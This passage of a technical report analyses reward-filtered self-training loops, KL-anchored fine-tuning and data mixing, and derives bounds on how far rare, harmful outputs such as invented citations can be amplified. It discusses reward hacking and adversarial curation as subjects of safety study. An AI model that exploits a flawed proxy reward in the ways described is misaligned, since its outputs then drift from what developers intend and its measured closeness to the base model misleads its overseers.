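| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.6 million | 506 | 4.0 |

Polynomial growth can be fast. With a top-tenth filter the exponent is 9, and five rounds of accumulation allow a W of 500. The once-in-a-million set from the earlier example passes 10% of output after 14 rounds, compared with eight when half the data comes from the base model. Later, accumulation limits the set less well than half base data does, because the original batch becomes an ever smaller part of the collection and the set's share slowly approaches 100%. Including the unfiltered first batch also helps limit W. If the developers accumulate only filtered answers, five rounds of best-of-4 allow a W of 56.

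The well-known research in which accumulation solves the problem of training on a model's own outputs doesn't contradict these figures, because it addresses a different problem, model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as the decline of generative models as successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. In its simplest form, it involves no reward filtering, and the damage comes from sampling error. A finite sample misses some rare outputs, the next model never learns them, and the losses build up.

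Accumulating data works well against that. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues with proving that the error stays finite when developers keep all earlier real and synthetic data. The formula for W is consistent with this, because without a filter K is 1, the multiplier (t + 1)/(t + 1) is 1, and W never changes. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that a model does not change when it is retrained without filtering on unlimited samples from all its past versions in fixed proportions. Reward filtering, however, pushes the model steadily in one direction, and old data only weaken that push.

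The two problems also call for very different amounts of real data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a simple next-token model that trains each round on a mixture of fresh real data and its own output. They derive the exact error after every round. With a constant sample size n and a constant real share α, the squared error settles at

R_0 / (1 − (n − 1)/n × (1 − α)²),

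where R_0 is the error of a model trained once on real data. For large n, a real share of 10% holds the error to about 5.3 times R_0 and a share of 50% holds it to 1.33 times. If the samples grow from round to round, the error goes to zero, and the real share may even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for estimating a bell curve from accumulated data. A reward-filtered loop has no such leeway. Ten percent of real data may well prevent collapse, but against a top-tenth filter it leaves a growth factor of 9.

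A loop can also avoid the problem by never selecting among the model's own answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each step fine-tunes the same base model on all the verified data so far. The pipeline chooses which new instructions to add, and a strong separate labeler answers them. Repeated selection therefore acts on the mix of instructions, and the factor K^T doesn't apply to the labeler's answers to a given instruction.

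### What the added data must cover

A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so the recursion applies to each prompt individually, and the relevant α is the share of unfiltered answers to that prompt. Developers often mix general pretraining text into fine-tuning data to preserve a model's broader abilities. If half of a training set is such text and the other half is filtered answers, α is still zero for every filtered prompt. Under exact fitting, W for those prompts is K^T, the same as without mixing.

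Real models share parameters between prompts, so general text probably restrains them somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee a bound. To get one, developers have to sample the base model on the same prompts that go through the filter, and in the right proportion for each. The worst case depends on the prompt with the lowest share of base answers, which can be far below the average. For example, a set with an average base share of 80% can contain prompts with ten kept answers and two base answers, where the share is only 17%.

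Fresh base samples are also safer than a stored set. A model fitted exactly to a few stored answers per prompt learns to overproduce any that are overrepresented by chance. For example, if an answer with a base probability of one in a million happens to be among ten stored answers, it makes up a tenth of them. Drawing new samples each round averages out these chance errors, but it requires keeping the base model available. In the fine-tuning loss, the fresh samples act as a penalty on the KL divergence of the base model from the trained model.

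Human-written answers change what the bound refers to. Let h be the distribution of human answers and suppose a fraction α of each round comes from it, while the loop still starts from p0. Applying the recursion step by step gives

p_t(x) ≤ α(1 − g^t)/(1 − g) × h(x) + g^t × p0(x).

This is also an original derivation. With best-of-4, a human share of 80% and five rounds, the expected cost is at most 2.69 times the cost of the human answers plus 0.33 times the cost of the base model's answers. With more rounds, the base model's term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the human term.

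Using human data instead of base-model data can be an improvement if people almost never invent sources and the base model often does, because a guarantee relative to people is then worth more. But that guarantee doesn't limit the ratio to p0, which may become very large for answers that people write and the base model rarely gives. If a few contributors wrote harmful answers, the loop may also multiply the frequency of those answers by up to α/(1 − g). Developers can't estimate the resulting harm by testing the base model, so they would have to measure how harmful the human answers to the same prompts are.

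### Experiments with mixed data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on classifier confidence, this time mixing in real images. They set λ to 1/2, so two thirds of each round's data were real images. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

The result fits the theory but doesn't test the bound. At λ = 1/2, the theorem requires K, the number of candidates competing for each kept image, to be below 3. K isn't reported, but one in every 20 generated images was kept, which suggests a K of about 20. If so, the growth factor could be as high as 6.7, and the theorem gives no ceiling. The real growth was probably much lower. The softer filter multiplies an image's probability by nearly 20 only if its reward is far above its competitors', and a good classifier is confident about most clear images, so their rewards are similar.

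Class proportions are also a poor measure of W. With two thirds real data, each class must make up between 6.7% and 40% of the output, however strong the filter. Even without real data, a class that starts at 10% can't become more than ten times as likely. A rare kind of image that exploited the classifier could have become a thousand times as likely without visibly changing the class totals.

The two smaller experiments used points in a plane, arranged in eight clusters or two crescents. Each round kept 5,000 of 10,000 samples by pairwise choice and mixed them with an equal number of real points. These settings correspond to K = 2 and α = 0.5, exactly on the threshold, where the bound rises by 0.5 per round and has no ceiling. Over five rounds, the distribution kept its shape and became denser where the reward was high. At that rate, five rounds are too few to show whether a loop has a ceiling.

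#### Curators who differ

A later paper, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derives the same threshold for curators whose preferences vary. If α is above (K − 1)/K, the model converges to the same limit from any starting point, and its distance from that limit is multiplied by at most K(1 − α) each round. For best-of-4 with 80% base data, the model gets at least 20% closer every round. Above the threshold, a small change in the reward changes the resulting model only slightly, whereas without mixing it can alter which outputs rank highest and so change the limit completely.

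For any finite number of candidates, whether the loop converges below the threshold is still an open question. For an infinite pool, the paper proves convergence under mild conditions at any positive base share, provided the base model gives the highest reward level positive probability. But the loop can still settle stably at a dangerous limit. Suppose the base share is 50% and each output in a one-in-a-million set has ten times the selection weight of any output outside it. The paper's formula for the limit then gives the set about 44% of all output, a W of about 444,000.

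#### Curators who attack

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the simulated users preferred classes with low numbers, starting with airplanes. The attacker reversed 20% of the preference labels, choosing the ones that would do the most harm, and the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Mixing in real images at several proportions moved the outputs back toward the real distribution but not toward what users wanted. They conclude that real data alone do not defend against adversarial curation.

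That conclusion concerns reward. The bound on W still holds under the attack, because the recursion depends on how many candidates compete, not on who picks among them or why. It also holds if the reward changes between rounds. With a base share above the threshold, an attacker can therefore make the model useless but can't raise its expected harm above α/(1 − g) times the base model's. This guarantee is more relevant for a developer worried about a flawed proxy reward, since a flaw that selection exploits has much the same effect as an attacker.

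#### Models that train on each other's outputs

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that learn from a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. The pair converges if both use a large enough share of real data. The paper also reports an experiment with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one filtered for warm colors and the other for cool ones, with half real and half curated data. Adding curated samples for the first model raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. This improved the model's own reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger.

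A short argument that isn't in their paper extends the recursion to this case. If both models start from the same base model and use the same α and K, neither model's W can exceed α + g times the larger of the two previous values, so the threshold and ceiling are unchanged. The argument fails if the other model started from a different base, because it may produce outputs that the first base model almost never would. A developer who adds another model's answers to a loop can't count them toward the base share.

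#### Preferences that follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which users' tastes drift toward whatever the model shows them. When trained only on curated images, a CIFAR-10 generator converged on the class that users favored at the start. Airplanes rose from about 10% of its output to more than 95% within 20 rounds, and with a different starting preference the generator converged on cats instead. When 90% of the training images in every round were real, the classes stayed close to equal under both starting preferences.

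As in the earlier experiment, most of this follows from the mixing proportions. With 90% base data, every class stays between 9% and 19% whatever the users prefer. Wei and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover the run either. At the sharpness of choice they used, the theorem requires curated data to make up less than one ten-billionth of the mix, but the experiment used 10%. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case and that larger shares of curated data work in practice.

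In their runs with less real data, the researchers tracked four classes and wanted each to keep at least 8% of the output. With 80% real images drawn evenly from all classes, the four ended between 9.7% and 11.3%. With 50%, they ended between 5.9% and 7.7%, not far above the 5% that mixing alone guarantees. The researchers then gave more weight to the classes at risk when choosing reference images. All four stayed above 8% with only 33% reference data, at about two thirds of the collection cost of the 80% run.

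A small, well-chosen reference set can replace a large general one for preserving variety, but not for limiting selection. Choosing reference images to support particular classes raises the minimum for those classes, but the upper limit on everything else still depends on (1 − α)K, which more than triples when α falls from 80% to 33%.

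## Penalizing divergence from the original model

Mixing base data into each round holds the model near its starting point through the training set. Developers can also write the limit into the training objective, as they commonly do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, the objective is to maximize

E_p[r(x)] − β × KL(p ‖ anchor).

Here p is the model in training, r is the proxy reward, and β is the reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. The penalty pulls p toward another model, called the anchor. A fixed anchor is always the base model, while a moving anchor is a recent version of p. For any β, extra rounds add selection for high proxy reward if the anchor moves, but not if it is fixed.

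### A fixed anchor

With p0 as the anchor, the objective has exactly one optimum:

p*(x) = p0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor exp(r/β) is called a tilt, because it leans the base distribution toward high rewards. To see why p* is optimal, rewrite the objective in terms of it:

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

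The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero at p = p* and negative everywhere else.

p* does not depend on the model's current state, so a developer who solves the problem and then solves it again starting from the solution, with the same anchor and β, gets p* both times.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so

W ≤ exp(R/β).

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the two-sided version, in which every output's log ratio to the base model lies between −R/β and R/β, where R is the reward range. To cap the probability ratio at W, a developer therefore sets β = R/ln W. With R = 1, a β of 0.434 matches the bound of a 0.1-quantilizer, and a β of 0.217 matches the bound of a 0.01-quantilizer.

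This bound is often loose. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(m/β), where m is the base model's mean reward. This gives a tighter bound, derived here, of W ≤ exp((R − m)/β). In the toy model with β = 2.06, the bound from the full reward range is 62, the tighter bound is 7.9, and the true value of W is 5.0. Developers can estimate m from base-model samples, but they can't reliably estimate R that way because the highest-reward outputs may be too rare to appear.

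At that setting, answer A (the one with the invented source) has a probability of 5%, the same as after one top-fifth round, but the mean proxy reward is only 6.99, compared with 8.08 for the filter. Tilting gives the most reward for a given KL divergence, which here is 0.39 nats, compared with 1.61 for the filter. But quantilizing gives the most reward for a given W, so using tilting to limit the worst case means accepting a lower reward.

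The tilt also depends on the size of the rewards, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. Suppose the designers assume scores never exceed 1, but a flaw in the reward model lets some output score 3. With β = 0.434, the bound for that output is 1,000 instead of 10. Clipping every score at R prevents this.

Rescaling rewards can cause the same problem less visibly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates 24 images per prompt in its main runs and rescales each group's rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one image succeeds and the other 23 fail, the success scores about five units above the rest, however small the raw difference was. With β = 1, five units of reward allow a factor of about 150. R therefore has to be the range after any such rescaling.

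A developer can avoid the problem of scale by combining the penalty with a rank-based reward. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of an output's percentile among base-model outputs and β is 1/(n − 1). When individual outputs are rare, a β of 1/9 therefore gives best-of-10 and a W of 10, even if the raw scores have no upper limit.

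### A moving anchor

Now suppose the developers replace the anchor with the newly trained model after every round. Each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), and after T rounds

p_T(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(T × r(x)/β).

If each round penalizes KL divergence from the previous round's model, the optimum after T rounds with penalty β is the same as the optimum for a penalty of β/T against the original model. For example, five rounds at β = 1 give the same model as one round at β = 0.2.

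Several groups have derived this result from different starting points. Lemma 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues shows that their softer filter, with unlimited candidates, tilts the model by exactly e^r per round. They note that t rounds equal one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/t, even though the loop has no KL penalty. Theorem 11 of Shu and colleagues proves the general result for exact weighted fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues use the same recursion to explain why image generators with moving references drift into exploiting their rewards.

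The bound becomes exp(TR/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.434, it is 10^T, the same as for repeatedly filtering to the top tenth of samples. Keeping the total bound at 10 over T rounds requires raising β to 0.434 × T, so five rounds need a β of 2.17.

In the toy model, a fixed anchor with β = 2.06 keeps the mean true value at 5.99 for any number of rounds. With a moving anchor and the same β, the mean falls to 5.49 after two rounds and 1.03 after five, when answer A makes up 40% of the output. The developers may see a KL penalty in the loss throughout, and its measured value may look modest in each round.

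Many methods move the anchor a small fraction η of the way toward the current model after every training step. If the update averages log-probabilities, which averaging the models' weights only approximates, and the model reaches its optimum at every step, the anchor's tilt grows by η/β per step. At η = 0.02, it grows by one full round's worth every 50 steps. Averaging therefore slows the compounding but doesn't stop it. Zhu and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion.

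### A partial anchor

A developer may want each round to improve on the last model while still feeling some pull toward the original. Let f_t be the target for the next round, meaning p_t(x) × exp(r(x)/β) rescaled to add up to 1. A partial anchor chooses the next model to minimize

KL(p ‖ f_t) + γ × KL(p ‖ p0).

This is equivalent to applying two penalties to the same reward, one for divergence from the latest model, with weight β, and one for divergence from the base model, with weight γβ. The long-run result follows from a short derivation that is new to this report.

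The optimum is a weighted average of log-probabilities:

ln p_(t+1) = (ln f_t + γ ln p0)/(1 + γ) + constant.

Measure the model's total tilt in unanchored rounds, so that p_t is proportional to p0 × exp(s_t × r/β). The target f_t has a tilt of s_t + 1 and p0 has a tilt of 0, which gives

s_(t+1) = (s_t + 1)/(1 + γ), and so s_t = [1 − (1 + γ)^(−t)]/γ.

As t grows, the tilt converges to 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, this limit equals the tilt from ten unanchored rounds, and the loop reaches half of it in seven or eight rounds. If the two terms have weights 1 − γ and γ instead of 1 and γ, the limit equals the tilt from nine unanchored rounds.

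The model converges to this limit because, once it stops changing, the penalty for diverging from its latest version is zero and only the penalty for diverging from p0 opposes the reward. The limit is therefore the fixed-anchor optimum with a coefficient of γβ.

| Rounds | Fixed anchor | Partial anchor, γ = 1 | Partial anchor, γ = 0.1 | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 10 |
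| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 307 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.3 | about 6,200 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | about 1.4 million | 10 billion |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 10 billion | no bound |

The table gives the upper limit on W when one unanchored round allows W to reach 10. A weak partial anchor does limit W, but the limit is too high to be useful. To keep the limit at 10, developers need γ = 1, or a larger β such that γβ = 0.434.

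Zhu and colleagues use a combination of this kind to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one task, the reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words in the picture. They gave the moving reference a coefficient of 1.0 and the penalty toward the pretrained model 0.1. The first coefficient is inside a squared-error loss, so the ratio isn't exactly γ. They also made the fixed penalty stronger for images with higher rewards, where exploitation is most likely.

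Updating the reference model quickly made the reward rise faster, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which a text reader scores highly.

Their comparison with other methods shows the same trade. ImageReward is a separate model of human preferences that none of these runs trained on.

| Training method | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
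|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT, with a moving reference | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with both anchors | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence, since the penalty lowered text accuracy by one point but raised the preference score by more than it had fallen. The gap between the second and third rows is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues anchor to a version of the pretrained model that uses classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely. AWM, another method in the comparison, rose from −0.64 to 0.96 on ImageReward when it also used guidance, so some of the benefit may come from guidance rather than the anchor.

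### Adding the penalty to supervised fine-tuning

The derivations so far assume that training reaches the tilted distribution. A reward-filtered loop instead fine-tunes on a set of kept outputs, and in that case the penalty's effect depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Let f now be the distribution of the kept outputs.

A forward-KL penalty uses KL(p0 ‖ p), an average over the base model's samples. Minimizing KL(f ‖ p) + γ × KL(p0 ‖ p) means maximizing likelihood on both sets of samples at once, and the solution is

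p = (f + γ p0)/(1 + γ).

This penalty is equivalent to data mixing with a base share of γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the penalty weight. A γ of 0.1 gives only 9% base data. The mixing threshold becomes γ > K − 1, so a filter that keeps the top tenth (K = 10) needs a γ above 9.

A reverse-KL penalty uses KL(p ‖ p0), which is averaged over the trained model's own samples. If the fit to f also uses reverse KL, the solution again blends log-probabilities, as in the partial anchor. A hard top-q filter gives discarded outputs a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite weight on ln p0 can make their probability nonzero. The penalty also doesn't change the survivors' relative probabilities, because they already match those under p0. The next model is therefore the base distribution restricted to the survivors, whatever γ is.

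The loop then compounds exactly as it would without the penalty, and W is (1/q)^T. In the toy model, three rounds of keeping the top fifth leave only answer A, even if γ is a million. The ceiling of 1/γ rounds applies only when selection is soft and leaves every output with some probability.

In practice, developers may combine the two directions by taking the ordinary fine-tuning loss on kept outputs and adding γ × KL(p ‖ p0). Neither of the results above covers that case. Setting the derivative to zero, another calculation made for this purpose, gives

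f(x)/p(x) = 1 + γ × [ln(p(x)/p0(x)) − KL(p ‖ p0)].

Under this rule, discarded outputs regain a probability of exp(KL(p ‖ p0) − 1/γ) times their base probability. With γ = 0.1 and a small KL divergence, this factor is about 1/20,000.

The rule also shows how far a rare, top-scoring set of outputs can grow. While the set is too small to fill the filter, each round's selection sets f(x) to K times the old p(x). Growth stops when the log ratio reaches (K − 1)/γ plus the current KL divergence. With a top-tenth filter (K = 10) and γ = 1, the ratio can reach at least e^9, or about 8,100. Limiting the ratio to 10 requires a γ of at least 3.9.

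The direction of the KL divergence also affects how well a model fits its target, which is separate from the target's distance from p0. A forward-KL fit spreads probability over everything the target produces, while a reverse-KL fit concentrates on what the target produces most. Sessa and colleagues compared the two by training a T5 summarizer toward its own best-of-8 distribution. The forward fit alone, which is plain fine-tuning on the winners, achieved lower reward. An equal mixture came close to the target by both KL measures and achieved about as much reward as the reverse fit alone. Their J-BOND method for large models uses that mixture.

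### Weighting base-model samples instead of filtering them

Shu and colleagues describe a way to reach the fixed-anchor optimum with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, BOLT, has four steps for each prompt:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Compute exp(r/β) for each one and average these values to estimate Z.
3. Give each output the weight exp(r/β)/Z.
4. Fine-tune on all the outputs, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.

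The method works because weighted fine-tuning fits the model to the product of the sampling distribution and the weights. Multiplying the base model's distribution by exp(r/β)/Z gives exactly p*. Shu and colleagues prove that, for base-model samples, no other weights give p*, except those that differ only by a constant factor for each prompt. By the same reasoning, training with the filters in STaR and ReST fits the model to different distributions, and more data or longer training will not bring it to p*.

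The difference is large when successes are rare. If the base model solves a problem once in 32 tries, an exactly fitted pass/fail filter raises its success rate to 100%, with a W of 32. BOLT with rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.434 raises it to only 24%, with a W of 7.8. A developer with a reliable checker would usually prefer the filter, but one who doubts the reward might accept more wrong answers in exchange for the lower W.

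A low W also limits how much information is lost by weighting the samples. No weight exceeds W, so N weighted samples carry at least as much information as N/W unweighted ones. In this example, they are equivalent to N/2.5 unweighted samples. A very small β would concentrate nearly all the weight on a few samples.

BOLT can't raise the probability of an output it never sampled. If the stored samples cover a fraction c of the target's probability, any model that outputs only those samples falls short of the best objective value by at least β ln(1/c). Further passes over the same data don't reduce that minimum gap. Developers need on the order of 1/p samples to find a solution that appears with probability p.

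To find rare successes more often, Shu and colleagues propose sampling the next batch from the improved model. If the weights stay the same, the anchor moves and selection compounds. Their Theorem 4 also offers a version that avoids compounding. When samples come from the current model p_t, each weight is multiplied by p0(x)/p_t(x), which keeps the target at p*. If the current model already matches p*, every weight is 1 and another round changes nothing.

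With this correction, repeated rounds still improve sampling, which is their main practical benefit, but they do not add selection. The correction requires the probabilities of whole outputs under both models, and errors in these probabilities can become large for long answers. It also fails for any output that p0 can produce but p_t almost never does.

Shu and colleagues tested the one-round version on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They compared this version with Refit, which uses the same base-model samples but weights them by raw reward, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

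| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Hours | MATH accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.72 | – | 55.80 | – |
| Refit | 89.23 | 6.96 | 58.36 | 14.31 |
| GRPO | 90.01 | 45.35 | 61.37 | 55.68 |
| BOLT | 90.67 | 6.79 | 61.96 | 13.79 |

Each figure comes from one run, so the small lead over GRPO means little. The gap over Refit on MATH is more convincing because it comes from the weights alone. An automatic checker supplied the reward, so the results don't show how the method behaves with a flawed proxy reward.

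### The case for moving the anchor

Researchers sometimes move the anchor because moving anchors often perform better in experiments, even though only a fixed anchor gives a bound.

Sessa and colleagues ran J-BOND, the method they used for Gemma 1.1, on Gemma 7B with two kinds of moving anchor. One was replaced by the current model every 50 steps, and the other moved 2% of the way toward it at every step. Both runs gained reward at the same rate, but the gradually updated anchor kept the model's KL divergence from its starting point clearly lower.

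At the same KL divergence, J-BOND also earned more reward than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, run with fixed-anchor penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND's divergence from the starting model grew steadily throughout training. Increasing its optional extra KL penalty slowed this growth, but that penalty also pulls toward the moving anchor. It can therefore delay the point at which W becomes dangerous, but it doesn't cap the divergence.

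The most direct challenge to fixed anchors comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. (Wolf and colleagues did the opposite, restarting the policy from the original model.) Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, both to supply the preference labels and to compare the final summaries with reference summaries. They tuned β separately for each method.

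| Model | Win rate, fixed anchor | Win rate, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the anchor worked better than fixed-anchor training with the same theoretical optimum. Like the other groups, they derive that after i reset periods, the optimum is the same as for a fixed anchor with coefficient β/i. They tried a range of weaker fixed penalties on Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. They also kept the anchor fixed and lowered its coefficient to β/i on the same timetable, so that the optimum was identical at every stage. This schedule beat a constant β but still did worse than resetting. When a reset run and a fixed run should have had the same optimum, their proxy rewards were similar, but the reset run's true reward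 was much higher.

Their explanation concerns the path that training takes. A maximum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it steeply. If true quality varies smoothly, similar answers deserve similar scores, so a proxy that scores two similar answers very differently must be wrong about at least one. Such pairs are rare at flat maxima, so the proxy should be more accurate there.

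Measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. After each reset, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, spiked and then fell. As it fell, the maximum became flatter and the reward model's errors on the current outputs shrank, so each new stage could start from a region where the reward model was more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues add that the new anchor keeps the model near that region, which lowering β alone does not do.

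The proof assumes that outputs are continuous and follow a Gaussian distribution, and that there is a meaningful distance between answers. Language models don't meet either assumption in any simple way. The proof also doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is consistently wrong, which a reward model might have if it gives high scores to confident invented citations of every kind.

The larger gap for worst-case bounds is that both the theory and the experiments concern averages. A win rate can rise by 16 points while one answer in a thousand becomes far more harmful, and nobody measured how much the probability of any output had grown. If training reaches its optimum at each stage, i stages allow a W of exp(iR/β), however flat the maximum is. If it doesn't, the true W may be lower, but it then depends on optimization details that aren't guaranteed. The results are good evidence that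 resets reduce ordinary reward exploitation in this setting, but they provide no evidence that resets restore the quantilizer's guarantee.

Resets also do not always outperform a fixed anchor. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they won at only one of three model sizes, by 17.4% to 16.9%, and lost at the other two, by 27.1% to 27.6% and 49.2% to 52.8%. Penalizing the gradient norm directly, without a KL penalty, did best at all three sizes, but that method has no anchor to provide a bound on W.

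Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, give another reason developers dislike tight penalties. They trained language models for many steps on one fixed batch of mathematical reasoning attempts. Performance rose quickly, then leveled off as the models drifted, and tightening the KL constraint only lowered the peak. They then used the overtrained model to teach the model that had generated the batch, and limited how far this student could move. The student did as well or better with a much smaller KL divergence, so much of the teacher's drift evidently hadn't improved its performance.

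A developer could apply this with a fixed anchor by always distilling back into the base model under a set limit. Chen and colleagues instead distill into the latest model, so their anchor changes with every new batch.

### Whether current training keeps a fixed anchor

The standard description of training still includes a reference model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, an overview from August 2026, describes it as a frozen policy, typically a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The overview also notes that the reference model adds computation because it has to process every sampled answer in full. A snapshot stays fixed only within its own training stage. If a developer runs three stages and freezes a new snapshot at the start of each, the reference model changes twice.

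Training recipes vary much more in practice. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025, dropped the KL penalty, while Kimi K2 kept one. They say that recent work with automatically checked rewards has generally removed the penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. Removing it is defensible when the checker is sound, but much less so when the reward comes from a learned model.

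Other methods keep a KL penalty but update the reference model during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that using a moving average of the model as the reference, combined with a new KL estimator, significantly improves GRPO. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains models to reason in a chosen language. Late in training, when the model is most prone to drift, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both at once substantially lowered performance, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

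A correctly anchored penalty can also be temporary. In *Beyond Pairs* (2026), the coefficient rises at first and then decays to zero by the end of training, so the penalty steadies the early updates but does not affect the final optimum. Limiting W then requires stopping training before the model reaches that optimum.

The same recipe averages the penalty over each answer's tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The bound exp(R/β) applies to a penalty on the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For answers of T tokens, a coefficient on the average has 1/T the effect of the same coefficient on the sum. If a developer sets it to 0.434 for 500-token answers, expecting W to be at most 10, the bound on W at the optimum is actually 10^500.

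## What a small KL divergence does not rule out

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while a few rare outputs become millions of times as likely. Developers who use a KL penalty often take a low measured value as a sign that the model has stayed close to the original, so they can miss such changes.

### How much a KL limit lets through

If the base model produces a harmful kind of output once in a billion answers, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that rate to at most one in 100 million, because it multiplies no probability by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

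Now take a model that produces the harmful kind in 10% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its KL divergence has one term for the harmful outputs and one for the rest:

0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 1.84 − 0.09 = 1.75 nats.

By this measure, the second model is closer to the base model than the quantilizer may be, although its W is 100 million. Making an output 100 million times as likely adds only 18.4 to its log ratio, and this increase applies to only a tenth of the answers.

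A general bound follows in two steps. Write E for the event. Sorting all outputs into E and everything else can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ p(E) ln[p(E)/p0(E)] + (1 − p(E)) ln[(1 − p(E))/(1 − p0(E))].

The terms that involve only p(E) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term −(1 − p(E)) ln(1 − p0(E)) is never negative, so it can go. What remains is

p(E) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p0(E)).

At 2.30 nats, this bound allows the one-in-a-billion event a probability of 14.5%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 13%. Making the event rarer helps little because p0(E) enters only through its logarithm. An event with a base probability of one in a trillion can still reach 9.5%. Tightening the limit lowers the maximum probability only slowly. At 0.1 nats, the one-in-a-billion event can still reach 0.68%. Keeping it to the quantilizer's one in 100 million would require a limit of about 0.000000014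 nats, which leaves no room for useful training.

Whether training produces such a model depends partly on how developers set β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Suppose harmful outputs score 1 and all others score 0. With β fixed at 0.434, the optimum makes harmful outputs ten times as likely, and the KL divergence stays almost at zero. With a target of 2.30 nats, the adjustment lowers β to about 0.053, where harmful outputs make up 13% of answers. This is the worst case, because real rewards also differ among ordinary outputs, which would use up some of the 2.30 nats.

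A reward model can contain such a flaw and still look accurate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes an automated judge that overrates a few rare bad outputs. The judge's average squared error on base-model samples is tiny because the bad outputs rarely appear there, but training can concentrate on them if the KL penalty is weak enough. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs with a combined probability of one in a million under the base model, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. By the paper's theorem, there is a 95% probability that 71 million labels on base-model samples would still leave about a dozen of the errors in place. About 1,500 labels would correct all of them if the samples came from a distribution tilted toward outputs that training might favor. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes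 and flattery, correcting the judge on base-model samples also left reward hacking in place.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

If the reward has no upper bound, proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

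Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t. The average reward rises by at least about c, since a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P0(reward > t)),

where P0 is the probability under the base model. With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising t makes the cost vanish while the gain remains.

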